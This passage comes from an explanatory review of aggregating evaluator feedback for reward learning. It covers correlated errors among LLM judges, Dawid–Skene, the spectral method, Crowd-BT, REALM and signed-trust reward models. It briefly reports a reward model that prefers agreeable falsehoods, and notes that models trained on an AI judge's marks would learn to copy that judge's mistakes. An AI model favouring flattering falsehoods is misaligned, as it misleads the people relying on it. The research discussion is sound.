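The way consistency is measured may also create part of its link with strictness. Someone who scores every prompt between 90 and 100 can never differ from their own earlier rating by 15 points, so they count as consistent however little thought they give to each prompt. Someone who scores everything between 0 and 10 also counts as consistent, but such people would weaken the link. The study therefore shows that inconsistent raters' scores can lean in one direction, but its evidence for a shared mistake is weaker than in the experiments with an answer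 key.

### Do AI judges make different mistakes?

Developers also use language models as evaluators. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether a panel of different models would offer independent opinions, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer on questions both had got wrong.

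On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, models picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Two Helm models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

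Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more of the same mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company, architecture and size. Kim and colleagues report that concurrent work by Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A developer who assembles a panel from the best models of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

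Some of these matching errors may not be shared misconceptions. If the answer key is wrong on a question, accurate models will all give the right answer and be counted as sharing an error, which could inflate the figures most for the best models. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so people who missed the same questions would probably also agree more often than chance. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people on these questions.

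Their measure is also of limited use for preference data, because when judges choose between only two answers, any two who are both wrong must have made the same choice. The extent of shared error then depends on how often judges are wrong on the same items. Kohli measured this more directly and found that, by this measure, nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent voters.

Shared mistakes also distort the scores from a single AI judge. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and marked other models' answers as correct whenever they matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because an error that both made counted as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it gave them no credit for correctly answering questions it had got wrong. Training a model on such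 marks would reward it for copying the judge's mistakes.

Replacing people with models thus changes which errors evaluators share but does not remove them all. Some errors may stay the same, since models learn from human writing and AI judges may have learned from human preferences. Models have the practical advantage that developers can easily change their instructions. When Sharma and colleagues placed a request for factual accuracy before each conversation, the Claude 2 reward model selected truthful answers more often, so part of its preference for agreeable falsehoods came from what it had learned to reward rather than from a lack of knowledge. However, an instruction cannot supply knowledge that a judge lacks. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure the error for each combination of judge and model.

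## How do algorithms estimate expertise without knowing the right answers?

A developer could use questions with known answers to find out which evaluators are reliable, but most preference data has no known answers. Expertise inference algorithms try to estimate each evaluator's reliability from the votes alone. They rate evaluators as more reliable when they often agree with the inferred answers, and they give reliable evaluators more weight when inferring those answers. Because each estimate depends on the other and neither is known at the start, most of these algorithms guess one, use it to estimate the other, and repeat until both stop changing.

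### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979, in *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm*. For items with two possible answers, it works as follows:

1. Take the vote as a first guess at the right answers.
2. Estimate each evaluator's error rate by counting how often they depart from the current answers.
3. Recompute the answers, giving more weight to evaluators with lower error rates.
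4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The weights in step 3 follow from Bayes' rule. If an evaluator is right with probability a, their vote multiplies the odds in favour of the answer they chose by a/(1 − a). Independent votes multiply the odds one after another, so their logarithms add up, and each evaluator gets the weight

weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

An evaluator who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, one who is right 70% of the time has 0.85, and one who guesses has zero. An evaluator who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

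Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each judge the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 47 pairs, Ana is outvoted on 11, and Ben and Carl are each outvoted on 21. If the majority is always right, Ana is 89% accurate, and Ben and Carl are each 79% accurate. Ana's weight is then 2.09, and Ben and Carl have weights of 1.32 each. When Ben and Carl outvote Ana, their combined weight of 2.65 is not much more than hers, and the formula gives Ana a 36% chance of being right.

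The second round replaces the majority's verdict with these probabilities. Ana gets 36% credit for each of the 11 pairs on which she disagreed with both others (4.0 in total), 99% for each unanimous pair (46.6), and 89% for each of the 42 pairs on which she agreed with only one of them (37.4). This adds up to 88.0 right answers out of 100. Ben and Carl fall further, to 74.6 each, because they lose part of the credit for the pairs on which they outvoted Ana and gain little from those on which they were outvoted.

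| Round | Ana's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Carl's | Chance that Ana is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 79.0% | 36% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 74.6% | 46% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 73.2% | just over 50% |
| After many more rounds | 95% | 70% | 78% |

From the third round on, the algorithm chooses Ana's answer even when the other two disagree with her. The counts in this example exactly match those expected from three independent evaluators with accuracies of 95%, 70% and 70%, so the final estimates are correct. A majority vote of three such evaluators is right on 89% of pairs, while the weighted vote, which always matches Ana's answer, is right on 95%.

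The method found the best evaluator without an answer key because Ben and Carl rarely make the same mistakes. They agree on 58 pairs, as expected of two independent evaluators who are each 70% accurate. If they shared a false belief, they would agree more often, and the algorithm would treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

The example uses a single accuracy per evaluator. Dawid and Skene estimated a table of error rates for each one, with a row for every possible right answer and a column for every answer given. The table can describe an evaluator who rarely rejects a good summary but often accepts a bad one. The method needs several labels per item, so it can't be used on a dataset like InstructGPT's, where most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor.

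### Hard items and specialised evaluators

A single accuracy per evaluator implies that every item is equally difficult. Whitehill, Wu and colleagues (2009) dropped this assumption in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, with a model called GLAD. It gives each evaluator an expertise and each item an ease, and combines them through the logistic function:

P(evaluator is right) = σ(expertise × ease)

An evaluator with an expertise of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, and 55% of the time on one with an ease of 0.1. A mistake on a hard item, where nearly everyone does badly, therefore lowers an evaluator's estimated expertise less than a mistake on an easy one. Expertise can be negative, for evaluators who are consistently wrong, but ease is always positive, so a competent evaluator's accuracy never falls below 50%, even on the hardest items. In the example crowd, the 70 evaluators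 with the false belief are right on 90% of ordinary items and 10% of misconception items, and no single value of expertise in GLAD can produce both figures.

*Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010) lets expertise vary by subject. An evaluator's chance of being right depends on a weighted sum of the item's features, with separate weights for each evaluator. A doctor might have a 95% chance of being right on questions about drugs and a 60% chance on questions about tax. The model can represent the example crowd's 90% and 10% if some feature distinguishes the misconception items. However, it has to learn the weights from inferred answers, so it can wrongly attribute the blind spot to the informed minority.

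The same problem arises in RLHF. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out that the reliability of feedback depends on who gave it and how well that person knows the relevant part of the task. They tested methods using expertise functions they had specified in advance, and treated estimating expertise from the feedback itself as a separate problem.

### The spectral method

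In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2014) estimate expertise using only the correlation between each pair of evaluators' votes. Their method doesn't alternate between estimating the right answers and estimating each evaluator's expertise.

A vote for the first answer counts as +1 and a vote for the second as −1, and the right answer y is coded the same way. An evaluator i with accuracy aᵢ has a score eᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect evaluator. When the right answer is y, the evaluator's average vote is eᵢy. For example, when the first answer is right, someone with 70% accuracy votes +1 70% of the time and −1 30% of the time, which averages 0.4.

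The method assumes conditional independence: once the right answer is fixed, one evaluator's error says nothing about another's. The average product of two evaluators' votes is then the product of their averages, eᵢy × eⱼy. Since y² is always 1, this equals eᵢeⱼ, and the unknown answer drops out. If each answer is right half the time, the votes themselves average zero, and the product is also their covariance:

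covariance of votes i and j = eᵢeⱼ

If one answer is right more often than the other, every covariance shrinks by the same factor and the pattern stays the same.

The covariance between any two different evaluators is therefore the product of their e values. A matrix in which every entry is a product of this kind has rank one, and multiplying it by the list of e values returns the same list, scaled up. The list is thus the matrix's leading eigenvector, which software can compute in a fraction of a second. Its entries rank the evaluators by accuracy.

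Ana agrees with Ben on 68 of the 100 pairs and with Carl on 68. Converting agreement to covariance (twice the agreement rate minus one) gives 0.36 for Ana and Ben, 0.36 for Ana and Carl, and 0.16 for Ben and Carl. Ana's e squared is then 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.81, so her e is 0.9 and her accuracy is 95%. Ben and Carl each have an e of 0.4 and an accuracy of 70%. Dawid and Skene's method gives the same answer but takes many rounds. Ana's e could also be −0.9, which would mean all three evaluators are usually wrong, and the votes alone cannot rule this out.

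The last step is a vote weighted by the entries of the eigenvector. These entries approximate the log-odds weights, because ln(a/(1 − a)) is close to 2e when e is small. Ana's weight of 0.9 narrowly beats Ben and Carl's combined weight of 0.8.

Only the covariances between different evaluators follow the pattern. The diagonal of the matrix contains each evaluator's covariance with themselves, which is 1 here whatever their accuracy. If these 1s are left in, the eigenvector gives weights in the ratio 1 to 0.83 to 0.83, which still ranks Ana first but would let the other two outvote her. Replacing the diagonal with values that fit the pattern solves the problem. The problem also matters less in larger crowds, where the diagonal is a small part of the matrix.

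### From labels to preferences

All these methods infer one right answer per item, but a reward model needs scores that also reflect how much better one answer is than another. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main ways researchers have built expertise into the Bradley–Terry model.

The scaled model multiplies the difference between the scores, ΔR, by a number βₖ for each evaluator k:

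P(evaluator k prefers A) = σ(βₖ ΔR)

The other model comes from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, who called their method Crowd-BT. Each evaluator reports the true preference with probability ηₖ and the opposite otherwise:

P(evaluator k prefers A) = ηₖ σ(ΔR) + (1 − ηₖ) σ(−ΔR)

The models differ in where they expect mistakes. The following table shows the probability that an evaluator picks the better answer.

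| Score difference | Scaled, β = 0.5 | Scaled, β = 2 | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% | 64% |
| 5 | 92% | almost 100% | 80% |

In the scaled model, errors are concentrated on close calls and even a poor evaluator gets obvious cases right, so it suits people who struggle to see small differences in quality. In Crowd-BT, an evaluator with η = 0.8 keeps making mistakes however large the difference is, so that model suits people who click carelessly or have misread the instructions.

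The scaled model also leaves the size of β undetermined. Doubling every β and halving every score gives the same probabilities, so the choices determine only the ratios between evaluators' β values. Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, estimate these ratios from choices alone, assuming that all evaluators share the same underlying utilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the scale depend on context and fall to zero or below, in which case an evaluator may tend to prefer the worse answer.

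Chen and colleagues first tested Crowd-BT on simulated evaluators. The task was to rank 100 objects, and ten evaluators judged each of 400 pairs. The researchers varied the evaluators' average quality (η) and measured the share of all pairs that the final ranking put in the right order. One version of Crowd-BT started by treating every evaluator as perfect, while another started with each evaluator's accuracy on five pairs with known answers.

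| Average quality | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone trusted at first | Crowd-BT, five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

Without known pairs to start from, Crowd-BT helped most at an average evaluator quality of 0.50, where good and bad evaluators cancelled out in the plain model. At 0.33, most evaluators were usually wrong, and the version that started by rating everyone as reliable produced an almost reversed ranking. It did worse than the plain model because it rated the evaluators who were right as unreliable. Five known pairs were enough to correct the direction of the ranking. Chen and colleagues thought such a crowd would be rare in practice, though they noted that poorly informed evaluators, as well as malicious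 ones, can be wrong most of the time.

Chen and colleagues also tested Crowd-BT with 624 evaluators on a crowdsourcing platform, who made 12,728 comparisons, each time judging which of two texts was harder to read. The 491 documents already had reading levels from 1 to 12, which served as the answer key. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley–Terry and 68.6% for a variant that, like the scaled model, adjusts for how sensitive each evaluator is to differences. Taking a majority vote on each pair first did worst, at 66.9%. The improvement over the plain model is small, as one would expect with a crowd they knew to be fairly good.

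Crowd-BT rated about half of these evaluators as perfect, although the ranking it inferred from their choices was wrong on 30% of pairs. This is partly because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, even a perfect evaluator can make mistakes between texts with similar scores. Crowd-BT also rates evaluators by how well their choices fit the inferred ranking, so a mistake that also appears in that ranking does not lower an evaluator's rating.

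### Learning the reward and the expertise together

Chen and colleagues gave each object its own score. A neural reward model instead computes the score from an answer's content, so researchers can use it to compare evaluators who have never judged the same pair. This lets them infer expertise with one label per comparison, which Dawid and Skene's method does not allow.

Czempin, Freedman and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise*. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the method fits a neural reward model and each evaluator's scale β at the same time, and β can vary with the situation. Czempin and colleagues tested it on an existing set of comparisons in which no decision affects later ones.

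Training adjusts both sets of numbers to make the observed choices more probable. Suppose that the reward model scores answer A above answer B by ΔR. If an evaluator picks A, the adjustment to their β is proportional to

(1 − σ(βₖΔR)) × ΔR

This is positive, so their β rises, and it rises most when the model was unsure that they would pick A. If they pick B, their β falls by σ(βₖΔR) × ΔR, which is large when the model was confident that they would pick A. The evaluator's choice also moves the reward model's scores towards their view. For equally surprising choices, this shift is proportional to βₖ, so an evaluator with β = 2 moves the scores four times as far as one with β = 0.5. A single training step therefore updates both the evaluator's β and the scores, whereas Dawid and Skene's method alternates between estimating the evaluators' reliability and estimating the right answers.

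In their main experiments, Czempin and colleagues assume that no evaluator systematically prefers worse answers, so β is never negative. They also use a small trusted set of comparisons to decide which version of the trained model to keep. This gives the method some outside information about which answers are right, even though it estimates expertise from the evaluators' own choices.

Hosseini and colleagues compared the two ways of modelling expertise on the same neural reward model. They used the preferences of five simulated experts to teach a simulated robot to walk. Two experts were reliable, two were random and one systematically preferred the worse behaviour. With Hosseini and colleagues' version of the scaled model, the robot reached a score of about 950. With a model of the Crowd-BT type, it learned more slowly, reached about 850 and later dropped to roughly 700. The comparison favours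 the scaled model because the researchers had added several adjustments to stabilise it and had defined the simulated experts by scales of 1, 0 and −1.

### Crowd-PrefRL

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied the spectral method to preferences. Its algorithm asks every member of a crowd to compare pairs of short clips of a simulated robot's behaviour, uses the spectral weights to combine the votes into one label per pair, and trains a reward model on those labels. It then trains the robot with the reward model and asks the crowd to compare clips of the new behaviour.

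The researchers simulated all the evaluators, giving each one a random degree of rationality, a slight tendency to care more about the end of a clip than its beginning, and up to a 20% chance of an accidental slip. Most of their error rates fell between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study had measured in people. Each evaluator was more likely to err when two clips were similar in quality, so the crowds did not strictly satisfy conditional independence, though their errors on any given pair were independent.

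The first experiment compared the spectral labels with a simple majority vote in 300 random crowds, 100 each of 7, 11 and 15 evaluators. The spectral labels contained fewer errors than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, and fewer than the best individual evaluator in nearly all crowds. The improvement over the majority vote was mostly between zero and four percentage points and was similar for all three sizes. It was larger in crowds whose members differed more in accuracy, because when evaluators are about equally accurate, their weights are about equal and the weighted vote matches the majority vote.

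To find out whether a few percentage points of label accuracy matter, Chhan and colleagues trained robots on labels from two crowds of 15. For the first crowd, the spectral labels had an error rate about four points lower than the majority's, and the robots trained on them performed better in all three environments (a walker, a four-legged robot and a running cheetah). In two of the three, they came close to robots trained on perfect labels. For the second crowd, the two kinds of label were about equally accurate, and the resulting robots performed about equally well, with at most a slight advantage for the spectral method. Chhan and colleagues believe that small gains accumulate, because a better reward model produces better behaviour for the crowd to judge in the next round. Their performance figures are averages over ten runs, excluding the best two and the worst two.

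The spectral weights can also reveal a minority with a different goal. In another experiment, 11 of 15 simulated evaluators wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly, and the other four wanted it to jump high. Based on their votes on 100 pairs of clips, the method gave the majority mostly positive weights and the minority mostly negative ones. The weights separated the groups only early in the robot's training. Later, the robot had learned to do both, so both groups preferred the same clips.

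With 150 evaluators, split 110 to 40, a clustering algorithm identified the two groups from the weights without the number of groups being specified. Chhan and colleagues then inferred labels for each group separately. The inferred labels matched the majority's true preferences on every pair and differed from the minority's on about 1% of pairs.

Chhan and colleagues assume that a majority of the crowd, at least 51%, judges by the true objective, with some noise, and that everyone else belongs to a minority with other aims. This assumption fails on the misconception items of the example crowd, where the method would have no basis for treating the 30 informed evaluators differently from the four who wanted the robot to jump. The experiments are evidence that the method can separate groups by how they vote, but it labels a group the "majority" based on its size. Requiring every evaluator to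 judge every pair would also be expensive with real people. Chhan and colleagues list this requirement and their use of simulated feedback as limitations.

### Expertise inference for language models

Several methods from 2026 apply these ideas to larger models and to data with few labels per item. *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, by Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, estimates the rewards of items and the competence of workers from pairwise comparisons, using the same kind of alternating procedure as Dawid and Skene. It allows for workers who are unreliable or who systematically choose the worse item. *RE-PO*, by Cao, Xu and colleagues, uses a similar procedure to train language models directly on preferences. It estimates how reliable each evaluator is and how likely each label is to be correct, and gives doubtful labels less influence on training.

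The Crowd-BT formula shows how such a method can judge a single label. Suppose that an evaluator reports the true preference 80% of the time, and that the current model gives their chosen answer only a 30% chance of being the better one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

If the evaluator's reliability were only 50%, the probability would be 30%, because the label would add nothing to what the model already predicted.

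*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) tested expertise inference on labels from real people. Its method fine-tunes a language model on classification and multiple-choice questions, so the data are labels rather than preferences. The method assumes that each label follows the model's prediction with a probability equal to the evaluator's expertise, and is otherwise a random guess among the options. Training adjusts the model and the expertise values together.

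The researchers compared REALM with training on all the labels unchanged, on the majority's choice, and on answers inferred by Dawid and Skene's method. The table shows how accurately a 250-million-parameter version of the language model Flan-T5 answered test questions when several evaluators had labelled each item. In the simulated data, one evaluator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time.

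| Data | Evaluators' errors | All labels | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | real | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | real | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | real | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | real | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | simulated | 44.9% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
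| Physical common sense (PIQA) | simulated | 48.1% | 39.3% | 35.1% | 64.8% |

On the first three datasets, estimating expertise helped, and majority voting was little better or worse than using every label. On the fourth, which was labeled by trained evaluators of similar quality, no method had a clear advantage. The evaluators' errors were real, but for each dataset Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the evaluators who agreed most and least with the correct labels, such as the top 150 and the bottom 150 of more than 4,000 people in the first. Expertise inference helps most when skill varies this widely, so the improvements would probably be smaller in an ordinary crowd.

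In the simulated data, where two poor evaluators outnumbered the reliable one, Dawid and Skene's method performed far worse than training on the raw labels. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the poor evaluators pulled its estimates towards a wrong consensus. The method started from the evaluators' votes and then rated the poor evaluators as reliable, as Crowd-BT did when most evaluators were usually wrong. Across all the simulated settings with one label per item, REALM beat training on the raw labels in 152 of 162 comparisons, by five percentage points on average. However, the simulated evaluators made their errors at random, so there was no group of items on which a false belief misled most of them.

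REALM's estimates were least dependable on questions with two options, the format of most preference data. On datasets with three to five options, it estimated the reliable evaluator's expertise at 0.81 to 0.99, close to the true value of 0.9. On PIQA, which has two options, the estimate was as low as 0.28. A random guess between two options is right half the time, which makes guesses harder to distinguish from knowledge. REALM still ranked the evaluators in the right order, which was enough to improve training.

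REALM's success on PIQA is surprising because two of the three evaluators were almost always wrong and usually agreed with each other, so the votes alone would favour the wrong answers. REALM probably succeeded because Flan-T5 had already learned some everyday physics. Its first predictions would then have matched the reliable evaluator more often than the other two, and training would have strengthened that match. But if the model had picked up the evaluators' misconception from human writing, as GPT-3 had with the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, its prior knowledge could favour the wrong answers.

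## Why can votes alone not separate a shared misconception from the truth?

REALM could use information already in its language model, but an algorithm that receives only votes has no such information. When most evaluators share a misconception, the algorithm cannot distinguish their votes from those of a crowd whose majority is right.

### Two worlds with the same votes

A misconception item from the example crowd has two answers, X and Y. Each of the 70 evaluators who share the disputed belief picks X 90% of the time, and each of the other 30 picks X 10% of the time. In the first world, described so far, Y is right and the 70 hold a false belief. In the second world, X is right and the 30 are mistaken. Ordinary items are the same in both worlds.

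| World | Right answer | Each of the 70 picks X | Each of the 30 picks X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Y | 90% | 10% |
| Second | X | 90% | 10% |

In both worlds, evaluators err independently on any given item, so these percentages and those for ordinary items determine the probability of every possible set of votes. Because the percentages are the same in both worlds, the probabilities are too.

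For any method that turns votes into answers, let q be the probability that it returns X on this item. The votes have the same distribution in both worlds, so q is also the same in both. The method is right with probability q in the second world and 1 − q in the first. A method that gets 95% of the misconception items right in one world therefore gets 95% of them wrong in the other. Adding evaluators would only give a more precise estimate of X's 66% share of the votes, which is the same in both worlds.

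By Bayes' rule, the votes leave the odds between the two worlds unchanged. A developer who sides with the majority is relying on a prior opinion that majorities are usually right, which is often sensible. Someone who considers the second world nine times as likely as the first should side with the 70 and expect to be wrong one time in ten.

Both groups in the example are equally skilled on ordinary items, so their accuracy there gives no clue about which group is right about the disputed belief. If the 30 were right on 99% of ordinary items and the 70 on only 80%, a developer might reasonably guess that the 30 were also right about the disputed belief. But this assumes that skill on ordinary items carries over to misconception items. The developer cannot test that assumption without information beyond the votes, such as evaluators' predictions of each other's answers or a few trusted judgements.

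### Why estimated expertise makes the error worse

Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority's answers and rates every evaluator by how well they agree with them. On misconception items the majority's answer is false, so the method raises its accuracy estimates for the 70 who are wrong and lowers them for the 30 who are right.

| Evaluators | True accuracy | Agreement with the consensus |
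|---|---|---|
| 70 who hold the false belief | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 30 who do not | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The estimates are exactly the reverse of the true accuracies. The following table shows the effect on a typical misconception item. Each figure is the weight of the votes for the right answer minus the weight of the votes for the wrong one.

| Weight of each vote | From the 70 | From the 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
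| One vote each | −56 | +24 | −32 |
| Log-odds of agreement with the consensus | −123 | +25 | −98 |
| Log-odds of true overall accuracy | −59 | +53 | −6 |
| Log-odds of true accuracy on misconception items | +123 | +53 | +176 |

Part of the change from −32 to −98 comes from the change of units, because log-odds weights are mostly larger than 1, but the false answer's lead also grows as a share of the total weight, from 32% to 53%. The algorithm also becomes far too confident, since a margin of −98 in log-odds means odds of more than 10⁴² to 1 in favour of the false answer. The next round starts from essentially the same answers, so the estimates stop changing. The spectral method also ranks the groups in the wrong order, giving each of the 30 about 78% of the weight of each of the 70.

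Knowing every evaluator's true overall accuracy would still leave the margin at about −6, because one number per evaluator doesn't show which kinds of items that person gets wrong. The right answer would then win by chance on about 28% of misconception items, up from almost never. Even an algorithm that started from the correct answers would drop most of them on misconception items in the first round and return to the false consensus in later rounds.

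Using a separate accuracy for each kind of item changes the margin to +176, because votes from the 70 then count as evidence against the answer they chose. But the votes fit equally well with the second world, where the 30 have the blind spot, so the votes alone cannot determine which group's votes to reverse.

### Evaluators whose votes count in reverse

Hosseini and colleagues studied a similar ambiguity with TriTrust-PBRL, their version of the scaled Bradley–Terry model for preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL). Each evaluator's multiplier, which they call trust, is near zero for someone who chooses at random and negative for someone who tends to prefer the worse option. The method reverses the choices of evaluators with negative trust, so a consistently wrong evaluator is still useful if training finds the correct sign.

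The choices alone do not determine the sign of the reward differences. Reversing the sign of every reward difference ΔR and every trust value αₖ leaves each product αₖΔR unchanged. A reward model that ranks everything backwards can therefore fit the choices as well as one that ranks everything correctly, but a robot trained on the backwards model would learn to do the opposite of what its designers want.

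Hosseini and colleagues prove that this reversal is the only ambiguity that matters if the comparisons overlap enough. Their theorem has two conditions, both of which ignore evaluators with zero trust:

- A chain of comparisons must connect every option to every other.
- A chain of shared pairs must connect every evaluator to every other. Neighbours in the chain must have judged at least one pair in common, and its two options must differ in reward.

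If two sets of rewards and trust values then predict the same choices, there are constants a ≠ 0 and b such that

R′ = aR + b and α′ₖ = αₖ / a

The proof starts from the logistic function, which gives different probabilities for different inputs. Equal predictions therefore require α′ₖΔR′ = αₖΔR on every pair that evaluator k judged. For that evaluator, the new reward differences are thus a fixed multiple of the old ones. Two evaluators who judged the same pair must have the same multiple, and the chain of shared pairs extends this multiple, a, to everyone. Adding up differences along the chain of comparisons then gives R′ = aR + b. The constant b has no effect because choices depend only on differences. Hosseini and colleagues also scale the trust values so that the largest has size 1, which leaves only a = 1 and a = −1.

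The theorem assumes that an evaluator's trust is the same on every pair. If trust could differ between ordinary and misconception items, and no comparison linked the two kinds, each kind would have its own sign. The first and second worlds also differ this way, since they match on the ordinary items but have opposite signs on the misconception items.

### The reliable-majority condition

The evaluators' choices don't determine the sign of the reward, so it depends on how training starts. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in every evaluator and a reward model that scores all options equally. The first training step then works like an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit in which everyone counts equally, so the majority determines the direction of the reward. Training then raises trust in evaluators who agree with that direction and lowers it for those who disagree, eventually below zero,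 which reinforces the direction.

This leads to the right reward only if reliable evaluators outnumber those who consistently oppose the truth, which Hosseini and colleagues call the reliable-majority condition. They tested it on simulated groups of four evaluators, each of whom judged separate pairs. A run counted as a success if the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5. The table shows the success rate over 200 runs, for the neutral start and for a reward model that starts with large random differences.

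| Evaluators | Neutral start | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 opposed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 opposed | 0% | 62.5% |

With three opposed evaluators, the neutral start produced the reversed reward every time and gave the one reliable evaluator negative trust. The large random start did better here only because its arbitrary initial direction often outweighed the majority. For the same reason, it failed in most runs where the majority was reliable. Smaller random differences, about the size a network has by default, did little harm.

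Hosseini and colleagues then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, random and opposed evaluators, with 100 runs of each. From a neutral start, the method found the right reward in about 99% of runs whenever reliable evaluators outnumbered opposed ones. At a tie it did about as well as chance, and when opposed evaluators outnumbered reliable ones it learned the reversed reward. Random evaluators made little difference except near a tie, because their choices favour neither side. "Majority" here therefore means more reliable evaluators than opposed ones, so two reliable evaluators can be enough in a group of ten if one is opposed and seven guess.

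By this count, the example crowd easily meets the condition, because everyone in it is right more often than wrong overall. But a method with one trust value per evaluator would give everyone positive trust and the 70 higher trust, so it would learn the false belief along with the ordinary items.

Hosseini and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to this situation, in which the fourth evaluator reversed only some choices and answered reliably otherwise. The method still found the right reward in every run, but it did not correct the reversed choices. It gave the evaluator a trust value near zero when half of the choices were reversed, and a slightly positive one when a quarter were. Only one evaluator in four reversed choices, and did so at random, so the other three could outvote that evaluator. In the example crowd, 70% of evaluators reverse their choices on the same items.

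### Signed trust in simulated robots

Hosseini and colleagues also added signed trust to PEBBLE, an algorithm that alternates between collecting preferences and training a simulated robot. They compared this version with plain PEBBLE and with RIME and MCP, two methods that guard against individual wrong labels. Three of the four simulated evaluators were reliable and one was opposed.

On Sweep-Into, a task for a robot arm, signed trust succeeded about 85% of the time, RIME roughly half as often, and plain PEBBLE and MCP almost never. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 100% of the time. A simulated cheetah scored about 800 with signed trust and at most 570 with the other methods. Signed trust also kept a high success rate at opening a door, while plain PEBBLE did much worse. The differences were smaller when the fourth evaluator answered at random. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge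 that RIME and MCP were not designed for an evaluator who consistently reverses the truth, so the comparison shows the value of knowing who gave each label more than the weakness of those methods.

In a walking task with five evaluators, an opposed evaluator was often more useful than a random one. With 500 comparisons, a group of two reliable, two random and one opposed evaluator led to a score of 533, while two reliable and three random evaluators led to 263. Replacing a random evaluator with an opposed one helped in three of the four pairs of groups that differed in this way, though the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. When opposed evaluators dominated the group, extra comparisons did not improve the score as they did with other groups.

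These results hold for simulated evaluators with fixed trust values of 1, 0 or −1. In the robot experiments, each evaluator judged separate pairs, so only the shared reward model connects their choices, and the theorem about overlapping comparisons does not apply. Hosseini and colleagues suggest future work on trust that depends on context and on external anchors to settle the sign.

### Experts outnumbered by people who guess

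The sweep over mixtures suggests that a few experts can be found in a large crowd if the others do not share the same wrong answers. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi, 2019) presents a method for this case, which assumes that experts are usually right and that everyone else guesses independently. On a question with five options, two experts who are each right 80% of the time give the same answer 65% of the time, while a guesser matches anyone else 20% of the time. Over 50 questions, two experts would agree on about 32, and a pair that includes a guesser would agree on about ten.

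The algorithm by Kawase and colleagues links every pair of workers and gives each link a weight. The weight is higher when two workers with the crowd's average rate of agreement would be less likely to agree as often as that pair did. The algorithm repeatedly removes the worker whose links have the lowest total weight. Of the groups formed along the way, it keeps the one whose weakest member has the highest total, which the researchers call the expert core. A second method, Top-2, uses the answer of the last two workers left when they agree. When they disagree, it adds the next most reliable workers until two give the same answer.

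In simulations with 100 workers, 50 questions and only four experts who were right 80% of the time, majority voting got 37% of answers right and Top-2 got 96%. With two such experts, majority voting got 28% right and Top-2 got 75%. Kawase and colleagues then used real answers to six difficult quizzes, which Li, Baba and Kashima had collected on a Japanese crowdsourcing platform.

| Quiz | Workers | Majority vote | GLAD | Top-2 |
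|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50 | 62.5% | 54.2% | 75.0% |
| English | 63 | 46.7% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| IT | 36 | 76.0% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Medicine | 45 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 94.4% |
| Pokémon | 55 | 65.0% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Science | 111 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 90.0% |

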